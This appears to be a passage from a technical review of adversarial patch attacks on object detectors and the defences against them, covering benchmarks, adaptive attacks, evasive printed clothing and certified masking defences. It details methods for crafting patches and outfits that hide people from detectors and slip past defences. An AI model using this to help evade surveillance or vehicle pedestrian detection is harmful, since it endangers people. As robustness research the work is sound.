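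By the same calculation, the trained detectors still do much worse on DM-NAP than on T-SEA. NAPGuard recovers 76% of the loss under T-SEA and 13% under DM-NAP, while SAC recovers 22% and 1%. Their IoU, which doesn't depend on how much damage the patch does, also falls on naturalistic patches. SAC's pooled IoU falls from 21% on T-SEA to 0.07% on GNAP, so it misses these patches almost completely. Ad-YOLO's falls to under 5% on both naturalistic methods. NAPGuard's falls from 77% to 11% on GNAP, even though Wu and colleagues had included two GNAP dogs in its training patches. PAD's masks, which don't depend on training with patches, are never very accurate, but they are about as accurate on GNAP's dog-like patches as on T-SEA's.

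Without a defence, AP under these five attacks averages 52%, which is too high to be consistent with the benchmark's overall average of 30.74% across eight attacks. The per-attack and overall results must cover different object detectors or images, so comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons with the overall averages.

SAC did poorly on noisy patches, although that is the kind it was trained on. One possible reason is that the benchmark pastes a patch onto each person, and SAC's shape completion can return an empty mask when there are several patches. The segmenter must also be partly responsible, because retraining it helped a great deal.

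Three defences also worked well against patches made for a different goal. Zheng and colleagues pasted patches that imitate a person into photographs without people, so a lower AP for people means a better defence. On YOLOv2, AP was 35.43% without a defence, 1.04% with NAPGuard, and zero with PAD or NutNet. SAC only reduced it to 18.23%. Ad-YOLO left it at 35.13% because it detects people as well as patches and labelled the patch as a person.

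Feng and colleagues found an even sharper drop for SAC than the benchmark did. The published F1-scores and false-alarm rates imply that SAC caught about 71% of the known attacks and 2% of the unknown ones. Its false-alarm rate was only 0.4%, so the low scores come from missed attacks. LGS did about equally poorly on known attacks (0.610) and unknown ones (0.617). Over the whole test, it scored 0.622, while flagging every image would have scored about 0.74.

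Feng and colleagues' own defence looks for signs of a hidden person rather than for the patch itself. It searches the object detector's output for boxes whose confidence is too low to count as an object but too high to ignore, because a hidden person often leaves such a box. It then pastes a small picture called a canary, such as a zebra, near each box. They optimise the canary so that the object detector recognises it in clean images but misses it near an adversarial patch. If the object detector misses the canary, the defence raises an alarm. A second picture, called a woodpecker, counteracts the patch so that a hidden person reappears in the output.

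They optimised both pictures using one attack method for each object detector. Together, the pictures scored 0.961 on known attacks and 0.947 on unknown ones, a very small loss for a change of method. The false alarm rate on clean images was 5.5%.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also built a detector that transfers well between methods. SpaNN applies 20 thresholds to the protected network's activations and measures how the strong ones cluster at each threshold. A small network then learns which cluster patterns indicate an attack. For person detection, they trained SpaNN on AdvPatch and tested it on a DM-NAP patch depicting a princess. Counting only patches that fooled the model, SpaNN's accuracy was 90% on INRIA and 86% on Pascal VOC, another photo dataset, compared with 66% and 57% for NAPGuard and 69% and 65% for Jedi. NAPGuard had done far better on DM-NAP patches in its designers' own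 tests.

Canaries and SpaNN both measure how the protected model reacts, instead of learning what a patch looks like. This may be why new attack methods affect them less. But each outperformed other detectors in a test designed by its inventors, and the independent benchmark includes neither.

### What more training data changes

If trained detectors fail because they have seen too few kinds of patch, training on more kinds should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on 60% of their images and held out two attacks: AdvCloak, whose patches keep working when cloth bends, and AdvTshirt, whose patches keep working on a moving shirt. For comparison, they also retrained SAC and Ad-YOLO on GAP, which NAPGuard was originally trained on. The table gives AP for people under the two held-out attacks.

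| Defence and held-out attack | Original training | Retrained on GAP | Retrained on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, AdvCloak | 4.17% | 63.19% | 71.29% |
| SAC, AdvTshirt | 34.27% | 45.06% | 64.47% |
| Ad-YOLO, AdvCloak | 18.29% | 21.04% | 22.36% |
| Ad-YOLO, AdvTshirt | 8.19% | 29.83% | 37.53% |
| NAPGuard, AdvCloak | 52.21% | Same as original | 73.16% |
| NAPGuard, AdvTshirt | 50.21% | Same as original | 70.89% |

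SAC improved greatly on AdvCloak, and most of the gain came with the much smaller GAP collection. So SAC's design can handle this attack, but its original training patches were too narrow. Ad-YOLO barely improved on the same attack, so more data doesn't help every detector equally.

The paper's headline improvement of 15.09 points is an average over seven attacks, five of which were also in the retraining data. It understates the gain on the two held-out attacks, where the average was about 29 points, compared with 10 on the other five. The held-out attacks gained more mainly because their starting scores were much lower.

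These results are good evidence that variety in training helps against a new attack method, but the held-out methods were not very different from those in training. AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, like several of the attacks in the retraining data, optimise noisy patches against YOLO models. A harder test would have trained the detectors only on noisy patches, held out GNAP and DM-NAP, and measured how many dog-like patches the detectors still missed. The held-out and training patches were also placed on photographs from the same pool of 1,000, and Zheng and colleagues don't say whether any photographs appeared in both sets. Some of the advantage over GAP could come from familiar scenes, or from training on several times as many images.

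### Why naturalistic patches get through

Wu and colleagues designed NAPGuard on the view that naturalistic patches are hard to detect because their fine detail (the high frequencies) blends in. Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies in five kinds of patch and found little difference in fine detail between the naturalistic and noisy ones. They argue instead that the difficulty comes from the data distribution, because detectors learn what typical patches look like and naturalistic patches are far from typical.

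To measure how far, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. A pretrained network turns every image into a list of features, and FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A low value means the network represents the sets similarly. Zheng and colleagues give distances for patches made against three object detectors, including Deformable DETR, which uses a transformer. The noisy patches here are T-SEA, AdvPatch and TC-EGA.

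| Patches made against | Between noisy patches | GNAP to noisy patches | DM-NAP to noisy patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 57–75 | 149–166 | 152–173 |
| Deformable DETR | 61–97 | 119–137 | 107–132 |
| YOLOv2 | 63–163 | 90–165 | 184–247 |

The distances fit the explanation very well for Faster R-CNN, reasonably well for Deformable DETR, and less clearly for YOLOv2. On YOLOv2, GNAP is closer to T-SEA and AdvPatch than TC-EGA is, even though TC-EGA is one of the noisy methods. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this exception and note that TC-EGA patches also evade NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. With NAPGuard protecting YOLOv2, AP was 73% under T-SEA, 68% under AdvPatch, 56% under DM-NAP and 47% under TC-EGA. The exception supports their view, because the patch that did best against NAPGuard was unusual but did not look natural.

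But FID is a rough measure here. It works best on large, varied sets of images, and each attack supplied only one pattern per object detector, so the sets presumably contain many copies of the same patch. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the naturalistic ones are also, oddly, further from clean images (156 to 159) than the noisy ones are (91 to 127). And none of the distances are between the test patches and the patches SAC trained on, which would help explain why SAC fails.

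The two explanations are also compatible, because fine detail is part of the data distribution. NAPGuard detected DM-NAP patches much more reliably after Wu and colleagues changed how it treats fine detail in training, so fine detail must matter to some extent. Retraining NAPGuard on examples of DM-NAP also helped, raising its AP for people from 71% to 86%. We would expect this improvement if the distribution explanation were right, but training on examples of an attack would probably improve detection regardless of why the attack was hard to detect.

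### New shapes and sizes

Zheng and colleagues compared patches of different shapes, including a square (T-SEA), a rectangle (AdvCloak), a circle and the outline of a dog. They concluded that NAPGuard does worse on irregular shapes because it can only draw boxes and was trained only on rectangular patches.

Their numbers don't support this conclusion well. NAPGuard's AP fell only slightly from 78.54% for the square to 75.49% for the circle and 74.09% for the dog, but it dropped to 52.21% for the rectangle, even though a box fits a rectangle perfectly. AdvCloak's rectangle was the hardest shape for all nine defences. The reason is probably the attack rather than the outline, since each shape came from a different method and we don't know how much damage each patch did without a defence. SAC even did slightly better on the dog (52.36%) than on the square (48.89%), although its shape completion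 searches only for squares. The tests in which Liu and colleagues changed the outline but kept the same kind of texture are better evidence about shape, and SAC held up fairly well in those.

The number of patches made little difference. Zheng and colleagues tested YOLOv3 with one, two or three T-SEA patches. From one patch to three, AP fell from 87.37% to 83.10% with NAPGuard and from 61.92% to 57.33% with SAC, about as much as it fell without a defence.

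Patch size matters more. In the benchmark, the defences located larger patches more accurately, but AP after the defence was lower, presumably because a larger patch hides more of the person and gives the attacker more area to manipulate. Very small patches can escape the detector altogether.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* isolates this second problem by testing NAPGuard on the paper's own patches, first in INRIA photographs and then in images taken from cars, where pedestrians are often small. On INRIA, NAPGuard reached an AP of 99.46%, so neither the new pattern nor the new method prevented detection. On four driving datasets, AP fell to between 42.92% and 58.15%. When the boxes had to fit the patches more closely, AP fell from 76.64% on INRIA to between 13.90% and 20.95% on the driving datasets. NAPGuard either missed the patch or drew a box that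 was too small.

The scenes and the size both changed, so both could have contributed, but size alone could make detection much worse. INRIA photographs average about 630 pixels across, while those in one of the driving datasets are 1,920 pixels wide. If NAPGuard resizes every picture to 640 pixels wide, a common setting for the network it is based on, a 30-pixel-wide patch stays about the same size in an INRIA photograph but shrinks to 10 pixels in the driving image. This is a serious weakness for a car, which needs to detect a pedestrian while there is still time to brake.

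### From pasted patches to printed ones

Printing changes a patch's colours, and the camera then adds blur, noise and compression. These changes can matter a lot. Feng and colleagues tested SAC against AdvPatch, an attack method it had trained on, aimed at the same object detector. SAC scored 0.952 when they pasted the patches into image files, but 0.000 when people held printed ones, missing all 280 attacks.

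For TC-EGA against Faster R-CNN, however, SAC's F1-score rose from 0.311 on 87 digitally pasted examples to 0.560 on 280 photographs of printed ones. Printing therefore doesn't always make a patch harder to find, and a score on digital images can overstate or understate how well a detector finds printed patches.

Training on printed patches doesn't necessarily help against pasted ones either. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on APRICOT's photographs of printed patches, AP for people fell from 52.21% to 43.85% under AdvCloak and from 50.21% to 41.27% under AdvTshirt. Ad-YOLO got worse on AdvCloak but better on AdvTshirt. APRICOT is small, which may have hurt as much as the difference between printed and pasted patches.

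For their own physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with a phone, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, five levels of light and a wide range of angles. That is 18 frames per patch, barely enough to cover each combination of distance and light once, so only the broad trends are reliable. Without a defence, AP rose from about 60% at 3 metres to 85% at 9 metres, because the patches became less effective with distance. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. The defences did better in brighter light, but the attacks were also weaker there, so some of that improvement need not be due to the defences.

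Defences that did well on digital images generally also did well on printed patches. LGS and NAPGuard both removed printed patches. PAD was the exception, and did worse than many of the others because it often masked people along with the patches.

PAD's compression cue is weaker on printed patches, which may be part of the reason. Without that cue, a person in front of a plain wall may differ from the surroundings almost as much as the patch does. PAD had no patch examples to overfit, so the problem is the cue itself, which worked better on the pasted patches that researchers usually test.

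## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker did not take the detector into account. An adaptive attacker also tries to evade it, and a detector that reliably catches ordinary patches may catch very few of the patches made this way.

### Two goals in one objective

If $x'$ is the attacked image, $s(x')$ the detector's score for it and $\tau$ the threshold, the attacker looks for

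$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x'), y\big) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; s(x') - \tau\big) \Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much evading the detector matters compared with fooling the model. The penalty is zero once the score drops to the threshold, since a lower score gains the attacker nothing. If $\lambda$ is too small, the detector flags the patch, and if it is too large, the patch fails to fool the model, so attackers try a range of values.

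Defences that repair the image, such as SAC and LGS, raise no separate alarm for the attacker to avoid, so the attacker treats the repair step $D$ and the model $f$ as one model and maximises $\mathcal{L}(f(D(x')), y)$.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors in this way and defeated all of them. They studied faint changes to whole images rather than patches, but their method carries over. One of the detectors was a network trained to tell natural images from attacked ones. On handwritten digits, it was 98% accurate against attacks that ignored it. To evade it, they merged it with the classifier into a single model with one extra class for "attack":

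$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ \big(Z_D(x) + 1\big)\, \max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

Here $Z_F$ gives the classifier's scores for its $N$ classes, and $Z_D$ is the detector's score, which is positive for an attack. As long as the largest class score is positive, the extra class scores highest exactly when the detector flags an attack. An ordinary attack that makes $G$ predict the wrong digit therefore evades the detector too. Every such attack succeeded, and the average change to the image was only slightly larger than without the detector (2.31 versus 2.05).

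Carlini and Wagner built $G$ this way to keep its values on a similar scale. If one part of an objective varies by several orders of magnitude, no single weight balances it against the other part, and the search fails. They found that the most obvious objective often made a defence look much stronger than it was, so an adaptive attack may fail because of a poor objective rather than a strong defence.

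### When the detector has no useful gradient

Many detectors contain steps that give the attacker no useful gradient. SAC, for example, marks a pixel as part of a patch if the estimated probability that it belongs to one is above 0.5. If a change to the patch lowers that probability from 0.80 to 0.79, the mask stays the same. The gradient through this step is zero, so the optimiser gets no signal that the change moved the pixel closer to the threshold.

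*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the usual remedy, which is to run the real step when computing the output but use a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The drop from 0.80 to 0.79 then counts as progress, and the optimiser continues until the probability reaches 0.5 and the mask changes.

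Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, used gradients of this sort against two early patch defences. One was LGS, which darkens areas with abrupt changes between pixels. The other, digital watermarking, masks dense areas where small changes to the pixels would strongly affect the classifier's loss. The attacker could place the patch only in the corners of the image. The table gives the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers under attack:

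| Patch size in pixels | LGS, ordinary attack | LGS, adaptive attack | Watermarking, ordinary attack | Watermarking, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42×42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52×52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60×60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The adaptive attack on LGS by Naseer and colleagues used the simplest substitute for the defence's gradient and succeeded only 18% of the time. Chiang, Ni and colleagues broke the same defence with a better approximation. They computed the gradient of the smoothing itself, which gave the attack enough information even though the steps that divide the image into blocks and apply the cut-off still had no gradient.

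In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence, to get past thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The designers of all thirteen had tried to test them with adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy worked on every defence, and the paper concludes that such attacks can't be automated because each needs careful tuning to its target. Surviving only its designers' own adaptive attack is therefore fairly weak evidence that a defence is robust.

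Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also recommend counting a model as failing on an image if any of several attacks fools it. If two attacks each fool a model on a different half of the images, the model is 50% accurate against each attack alone, but an attacker who can try both always succeeds.

### Why did SAC fail one adaptive test and pass another?

Zheng and colleagues benchmarked nine defences against adaptive attacks. For five of them (SAC, Z-mask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet), they reproduced the adaptive attack from the defence's own paper. For Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, they added the patch detector's output to the attack's objective, and for LGS they rewarded smooth patches. They report that attackers can easily bypass SAC, while PAD remains relatively robust.

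The result for SAC contradicts the SAC paper, where the adaptive attack lowered mAP on COCO by only one point more than ordinary patches did. This is surprising, since the benchmark reproduced that paper's attack. But the tests differ in several ways, assuming that the adaptive patches followed the benchmark's usual recipe:

- Liu and colleagues optimised a new patch for every image and position, while the benchmark optimises one patch to work on many images.
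- Liu and colleagues let the pixels vary freely, while the benchmark penalises abrupt changes, so its patches are smoother than those SAC trained on.
- The SAC test used patches of a fixed size that shape completion could handle. The benchmark scales a patch to every person in the picture, and SAC may return an empty mask when there are several patches.
- The SAC paper averages AP over all object categories, most of which have no patch on them in a given picture. The benchmark measures AP only for people, who all wear one.

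The first difference should have made the benchmark easier for SAC, because a patch that only has to work in one scene can be stronger. The smoother texture, the number of patches and the choice of metric are more likely reasons for the poor result.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, provide a third test. They made AdvPatch patches designed to get past each defence and tested them on INRIA with Faster R-CNN as the protected model:

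| Defence | AP on clean images | AP under adaptive AdvPatch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% |
| LGS | 95.9% | 24.1% |
| PatchZero | 96.2% | 38.5% |
| Ad-YOLO | 90.0% | 39.0% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 57.1% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% |

SAC recovered about a third of the lost AP here, much less than its designers' results suggest. PatchZero gave almost no protection, and LGS did worse than no defence. Li and colleagues call SAC the best of the defences that don't retrain the object detector, but Jedi scores higher in their results.

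### PAD survived an indirect attack

PAD did well in the benchmark partly because it was hard to attack. Zheng and colleagues considered the gradients of its segmentation model, SAM, impossible to trace, so they constrained the patch to resemble its surroundings in content and image quality, the two properties PAD checks, instead of optimising it against PAD's output.

This is weak evidence that PAD is robust. SAM is a neural network, so much of it does have gradients. The steps around the network block them, such as discarding near-duplicate segments and keeping only the hottest 20% of pixels. An attacker could approximate these steps, as others did with LGS, or avoid gradients by making random changes and keeping those that help. An attacker could also ignore SAM and try to lower the values in PAD's heat map, since PAD removes a segment only if at least half of it is hot.

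The indirect attack was also difficult because one patch can't resemble the surroundings of every person in a thousand photographs. Jing and colleagues argued that an attacker might therefore need a new patch for every scene. That would inconvenience someone who wants a shirt that works anywhere, but someone attacking one fixed camera has only one background to match.

PAD's slowness may also protect it. In the benchmark, it took about 32 seconds per image, so 10,000 trial images would take nearly four days on one machine. But an attacker can shorten this by using more machines, and 32 seconds per image is too slow for use in a car.

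Zheng and colleagues also found DIFFender harder to attack than NutNet, and attribute this to the randomness in DIFFender's diffusion model. An attacker can average over random draws, just as the makers of printed patches average over angles and lighting, but each draw requires another slow run of the model.

### Does hiding a cue weaken the attack?

Jedi detects patches by their high entropy, and Z-mask by the unusually strong activations they cause. Zheng and colleagues claim in their benchmark that these properties are universal to patches, and that adaptive attacks on the two defences fail because suppressing the properties also weakens the patch. If this is right, a detector based on such a property would keep working against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

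The claim has some support, since the entropy limit Tarchoun and colleagues tested made their patches much less successful. Jedi also did best of the detectors in the table above, but AP was still 28 points lower than on clean images, so the adaptive patch kept much of its effect.

Zhang and colleagues tested Feature Norm Clipping (FNC), which caps strong activations, against patches of different sizes, and their results suggest that the trade-off depends on patch size. The edge of each patch was a fixed fraction of the diagonal of the person's bounding box, 0.2 at the standard size and 0.3 at the largest. For a person 100 pixels wide and 300 tall, those edges are 63 and 95 pixels long. Every patch was 300×300 pixels before scaling, so a larger patch covered more of the person but gave the attacker no additional pixels to choose.

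At the standard patch size, AP with FNC was at least 53% against adaptive patches, compared with 37.3% for the undefended object detector. Avoiding strong activations therefore made the attack less effective. At the largest size, with 2.25 times the area, FNC no longer gave any advantage. A small patch may need extreme activations to override the rest of the picture, while a larger one can spread the same influence over more pixels.

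The same reasoning applies to entropy. If a patch needs a certain amount of detail in total, a pattern with eight times the area needs only an eighth as much per unit area. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Jedi's AP was 64.4% against adaptive patches but only 2.3% and 0.7% against two kinds of adaptive clothing.

Those two scores show that adaptive attacks on Jedi can succeed, but they don't prove that the clothing had low entropy. Jedi may have found the pattern and then painted over the person wearing it, which would lower AP just as much. High entropy and strong activations may be hard to avoid in a small patch, but nobody has shown that all localised perturbations have them.

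### One outfit against nine defences

Zhang and colleagues then tested clothing, because a person carrying a very large board is conspicuous. They optimised the pattern on a 3D model of a person, rendered from many angles in front of 376 background images, and kept another 130 backgrounds for testing. Cloth never sits exactly where a simulation puts it, so they also shifted the pattern slightly at each step, which made the attack less sensitive to body shape and tailoring.

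In simulation, the undefended Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.52% when people wore clothes with a random pattern and 0.03% when they wore the optimised pattern. With SAC, NAPGuard or Jedi in front of the object detector, AP on the optimised pattern was 0.43%, 0.08% and 5.32% respectively. SAC also reduced AP on the random pattern to 48.46%, presumably because it often mistook harmless clothing for a patch and removed the person.

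FNC and an object detector trained adversarially (AT) on faint changes to the whole image took more effort to defeat. The AT detector still had an AP of 62.65% against the pattern. Zhang and colleagues therefore optimised a single pattern for their final outfit jointly against the undefended model, the AT model and the FNC model.

They printed this pattern and three others on cloth and filmed two people turning in a circle. An attack counted as successful if the object detector gave no box with a confidence above 0.5 that overlapped the person well. The table compares the joint outfit with one optimised only against the undefended model. IDBD looks for high entropy and abrupt changes, APE looks for unusual activations, and UDF adds a trained frame around the picture.

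| Defence | ASR, outfit made against the undefended model | ASR, joint outfit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| AT | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| UDF | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| APE | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 98.44% |

The joint outfit succeeded in at least 64.84% of frames against every defence, and in 96.09% without a defence. The abstract gives the latter figure as 96.06%, which is probably a typo, because all the percentages in the results table fit whole numbers out of 128 frames, and 96.09% is 123 of them. The sample is small, but the differences between the weakest and strongest defences are much too large to be due to chance.

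The joint outfit is an adaptive attack, but it was optimised to get past only AT and FNC, not SAC, Jedi or NAPGuard. The latter three failed against an unfamiliar kind of perturbation, so the result is as much evidence about generalisation as about adaptive attackers. Each of the four outfits had exactly the same attack success rate against SAC and NAPGuard as with no defence, which suggests that these two defences hardly ever marked the clothes as a patch.

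More surprisingly, the joint outfit succeeded 82.81% of the time against LGS, compared with 28.12% for the first outfit, even though LGS played no part in the optimisation. Designing the pattern to evade two defences apparently helped it evade others too, so an attacker may not need to know exactly which defence a camera uses.

Most defences did better when the person was side-on to the camera, where less of the pattern was visible. From the front, the joint outfit succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. LGS and UDF also did better at greater distances, particularly beyond 6 metres. Jedi had the best AP against this outfit in simulation but ranked fifth of the nine defences in the physical test. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the limited realism of the 3D rendering.

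### Training the object detector instead

Masking clothes that cover most of a person also removes most of the person. PBCAT avoids this problem because it doesn't look for the perturbation at all. Li and colleagues train the object detector itself to find people and other objects despite an attack:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta_p,\, \delta_g} \; \mathcal{L}\big( f_\theta(x + \delta_p \odot M + \delta_g),\, y \big) \Big]$$

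Here $\theta$ denotes the object detector's weights. The mask $M$ confines the strong change $\delta_p$ to patches, where it can alter each pixel value by up to 64 out of 255. The faint change $\delta_g$ covers the whole image and can alter each pixel value by up to 4.

Training adds a patch to each object with 50% probability, at a random position inside the object's box. The method divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, because changes there do the most damage. It uses the same gradients for the attack and the training step, so training takes about as much computation as usual.

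The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP for people when the attacker has full access to the model. The two clothing attacks, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, did not appear in training. The earlier method is adversarial training on faint changes alone.

| Training | Clean images (INRIA) | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint changes only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
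| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Li and colleagues compared PBCAT with patch defences including SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard, none of which exceeded 6% against either kind of clothing.

Training on patches alone would not have achieved this. An object detector trained that way had an AP of 35.4% under AdvPatch, no better than one trained ordinarily, and less than 2% under either clothing attack. Adding the faint changes to training raised AP to 72.8% under AdvPatch and to 24.9% and 19.5% under the clothing attacks. Selecting the most vulnerable squares accounted for the rest of the improvement. Using larger patches in training made the results worse, perhaps because they destroyed too much of the object for the network to learn anything.

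PBCAT also helped two other object detectors, but unevenly. On DN-DETR, which uses a transformer, AP was 56.8% under AdvCaT and only 16.8% under AdvTexture. PBCAT requires retraining every model it protects and doesn't alert the operator to attempted attacks. The physical evidence consists of four existing videos, in which the trained model found the person in most frames.

Detection and training can also be combined. ASD paired with an adversarially trained object detector scored about ten points higher than PBCAT under both AdvPatch and AdvTexture, and slightly lower under AdvCaT. The tests look similar, but no study has compared the two methods directly.

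### Could an attacker keep the segment count low?

Nobody appears to have tested an adaptive attack on the infrared segment counter. In one respect it should be easier to attack than PAD, because the infrared attack's random search doesn't use gradients. An attacker could simply add a penalty for the segment count and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x') + \lambda \max\big(0,\; \lvert \mathcal{F}(x') \rvert - \nu \big)$$

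where $\mathcal{F}(x')$ is the set of segments that SAM returns and $\nu$ is the alarm threshold. It doesn't matter that the count is a whole number or that SAM is hard to differentiate. SAM is public, and Zimmer and colleagues published their thresholds.

The main drawback for the attacker is the extra time. The search for a physical pattern uses up to 2,500 queries. If SAM took one second per image, checking the count would add about 42 minutes, or 14 hours if the attacker tested 20 variations of the scene at every step. That delay is acceptable for a pattern that the attacker can print once and use repeatedly.

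We don't know whether any pattern with a low count would still fool the classifier. The nearest evidence comes from experiments by Zimmer and colleagues, who varied the number and size of the projected squares. On their own dataset of signs photographed under real infrared light, patterns of 16 squares succeeded every time. With simulated light, 16 squares succeeded 88% of the time and 192 squares 94%.

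Attacks that used fewer squares succeeded less often in brighter surroundings. At 2,000 lux, an untargeted attack on German signs needed about 32 squares to succeed roughly 90% of the time. It took at least 96 squares for both speed-limit attacks to exceed 90%.

They also varied the size of the squares on images 32 pixels wide, trying to make the classifier report the lowest speed limit. Covering 256 pixels takes 256 squares with one-pixel edges, 64 with two-pixel edges or 16 with four-pixel edges. Averaged over several amounts of coverage, the attack succeeded 83.3% of the time with one-pixel edges, 88.4% with two-pixel edges and 75.5% with four-pixel edges, so the coarsest patterns were weaker but still usually worked.

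The number of segments can differ from the number of squares, because neighbouring squares merge into larger shapes and the lit gaps between them can form segments too. If squares fall at random on a full 16 by 16 grid, 16 of them create about 56 borders between shifted and unshifted cells, and 128 create about 241. With 192 squares, the number of borders falls to about 181 because most of the squares touch.

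Even 16 separate squares might be too many to evade the detector. If a clean sign has ten segments and each square adds one, the total is 26, which is above the static threshold of 22. The attacker would then have to join some of the squares or use fewer shapes. The search in these experiments was designed only to fool the classifier, not to keep the segment count low, and the team did not report segment counts for its patterns. The experiments show that the attack can work with much simpler patterns than the usual 192 squares, but they do not test whether those patterns evade the detector.

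Patches made of superpixels, which are small groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, offer a little more evidence. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) gave every superpixel in a patch a single colour so that the pattern would survive changes in distance. They tried between 500 and 4,000 superpixels per patch. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 did little to hide people from YOLOv2, and larger numbers brought no further improvement.

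This result gives segment counting only limited support. An effective patch seems to need about a thousand regions, but these are superpixels, which the method creates even in a plain area. SAM might return the whole patch as one object. Hiding a person from an object detector is also a different task from changing the label of a sign, for which 16 squares were sometimes enough.

Bagley and colleagues also found a way to pass gradients through the clustering step, which people usually treat as non-differentiable. They assume that a tiny change to a pixel doesn't move it to another group. Each pixel in a group of $n$ then contributes $1/n$ of the group's colour, which gives the optimiser a usable gradient. This supports the suspicion that PAD's segmentation step is less of a barrier than it seems. The technique doesn't show an attacker how to lower a segment count, because the user of the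 clustering method sets the number of groups in advance.

### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

A designer can respond to an adaptive attack by retraining on it, and the attacker can then attack the new model. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) repeated this cycle with YOLOv10 in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. They optimised a patch against the ordinary model, retrained the model on that patch, then optimised a new patch against the retrained model, continuing for five rounds of retraining. They hardened the object detector itself and used no separate patch detector, but a team that keeps updating a patch segmenter would face a similar cycle.

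They tried four versions, adding either one or three new patches per round and training on either the latest patches alone or all patches so far. To separate the effect of the attack from that of covering part of a person, they compared each result with the result for plain grey patches of the same size. AP for people, averaged over several levels of box overlap, was 0.59 on clean images and 0.52 with grey patches.

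When each round of retraining used one new patch and no older ones, adversarial patches lowered AP by another 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16. Retraining helped against patches made for the original model, but patches from later rounds did more damage on average, so the attacker kept finding new weaknesses.

Using three patches per round improved the results, but a model retrained on the newest patches became worse at handling those from the round before. Keeping all the older patches in the training data solved this. A designer who updates a detector after each new attack should therefore keep training it on the old attacks too.

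Some of the later patches also transferred better to other models. Bayer and colleagues tested them on 21 YOLO models that had never trained on patches. When the retraining had included all earlier patches, the new patches tended to become more damaging from round to round, though not steadily. They tended to become less damaging when it had included only the latest ones.

In all four versions, retraining restored only part of the performance lost to new patches. Bayer and colleagues caution that other settings could produce stronger patches, and say they can't tell whether the cycle would settle. Each patch took about three and a half hours to optimise, which limited how many rounds they could run.

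## Can detection be guaranteed against attacks nobody has tried?

Certified defences avoid the cycle of attack and retraining. They come with a proof that, on a given image, no patch up to a stated size can defeat the defence, whatever pixels it contains and whatever the attacker knows. The proof therefore covers unseen attacks as well as seen ones. But it holds for only some images, and only if the patch is no larger than the designers assumed.

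Chiang, Ni and colleagues, who broke the LGS smoothing defence, also built the first certified patch defence. Training it took so much computation that it worked only for small networks and small images. On CIFAR-10, it certified 30.8% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. *PatchCleanser* later certified 89.1% in the same test.

### Hiding the patch without finding it

*PatchCleanser* and most of its successors cover parts of the image with masks from a fixed set. The designers place the masks so that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever the attacker puts it. Let $m$ be 1 on the pixels that this mask hides and 0 elsewhere. The clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$ differ only inside the patch, so

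$$x' \odot (1-m) = x \odot (1-m) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f\big(x' \odot (1-m)\big) = f\big(x \odot (1-m)\big)$$

The classifier $f$ receives the same input in both cases, so it makes the same prediction. Even an attacker who knows the classifier and every mask cannot influence that prediction.

The defender can detect an attack without knowing which mask covers the patch. Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under each mask. If a patch then makes it predict a wrong label, the mask that covers the patch restores the right one, and the disagreement reveals the attack. Minority Reports, an early certified detector, works on this principle.

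Recovering the correct label takes a second round of masking. Suppose an image of a stop sign is a strip of 12 pixels, and an attacker can change any two neighbouring pixels. Four masks of four pixels each are enough to ensure that at least one hides both changed pixels: A hides pixels 1–4, B hides 4–7, C hides 7–10 and D hides 9–12. In general, if the masks start up to $s$ pixels apart and the patch is $p$ pixels wide, each mask must be at least $p+s-1$ pixels wide, which here is $2+3-1=4$.

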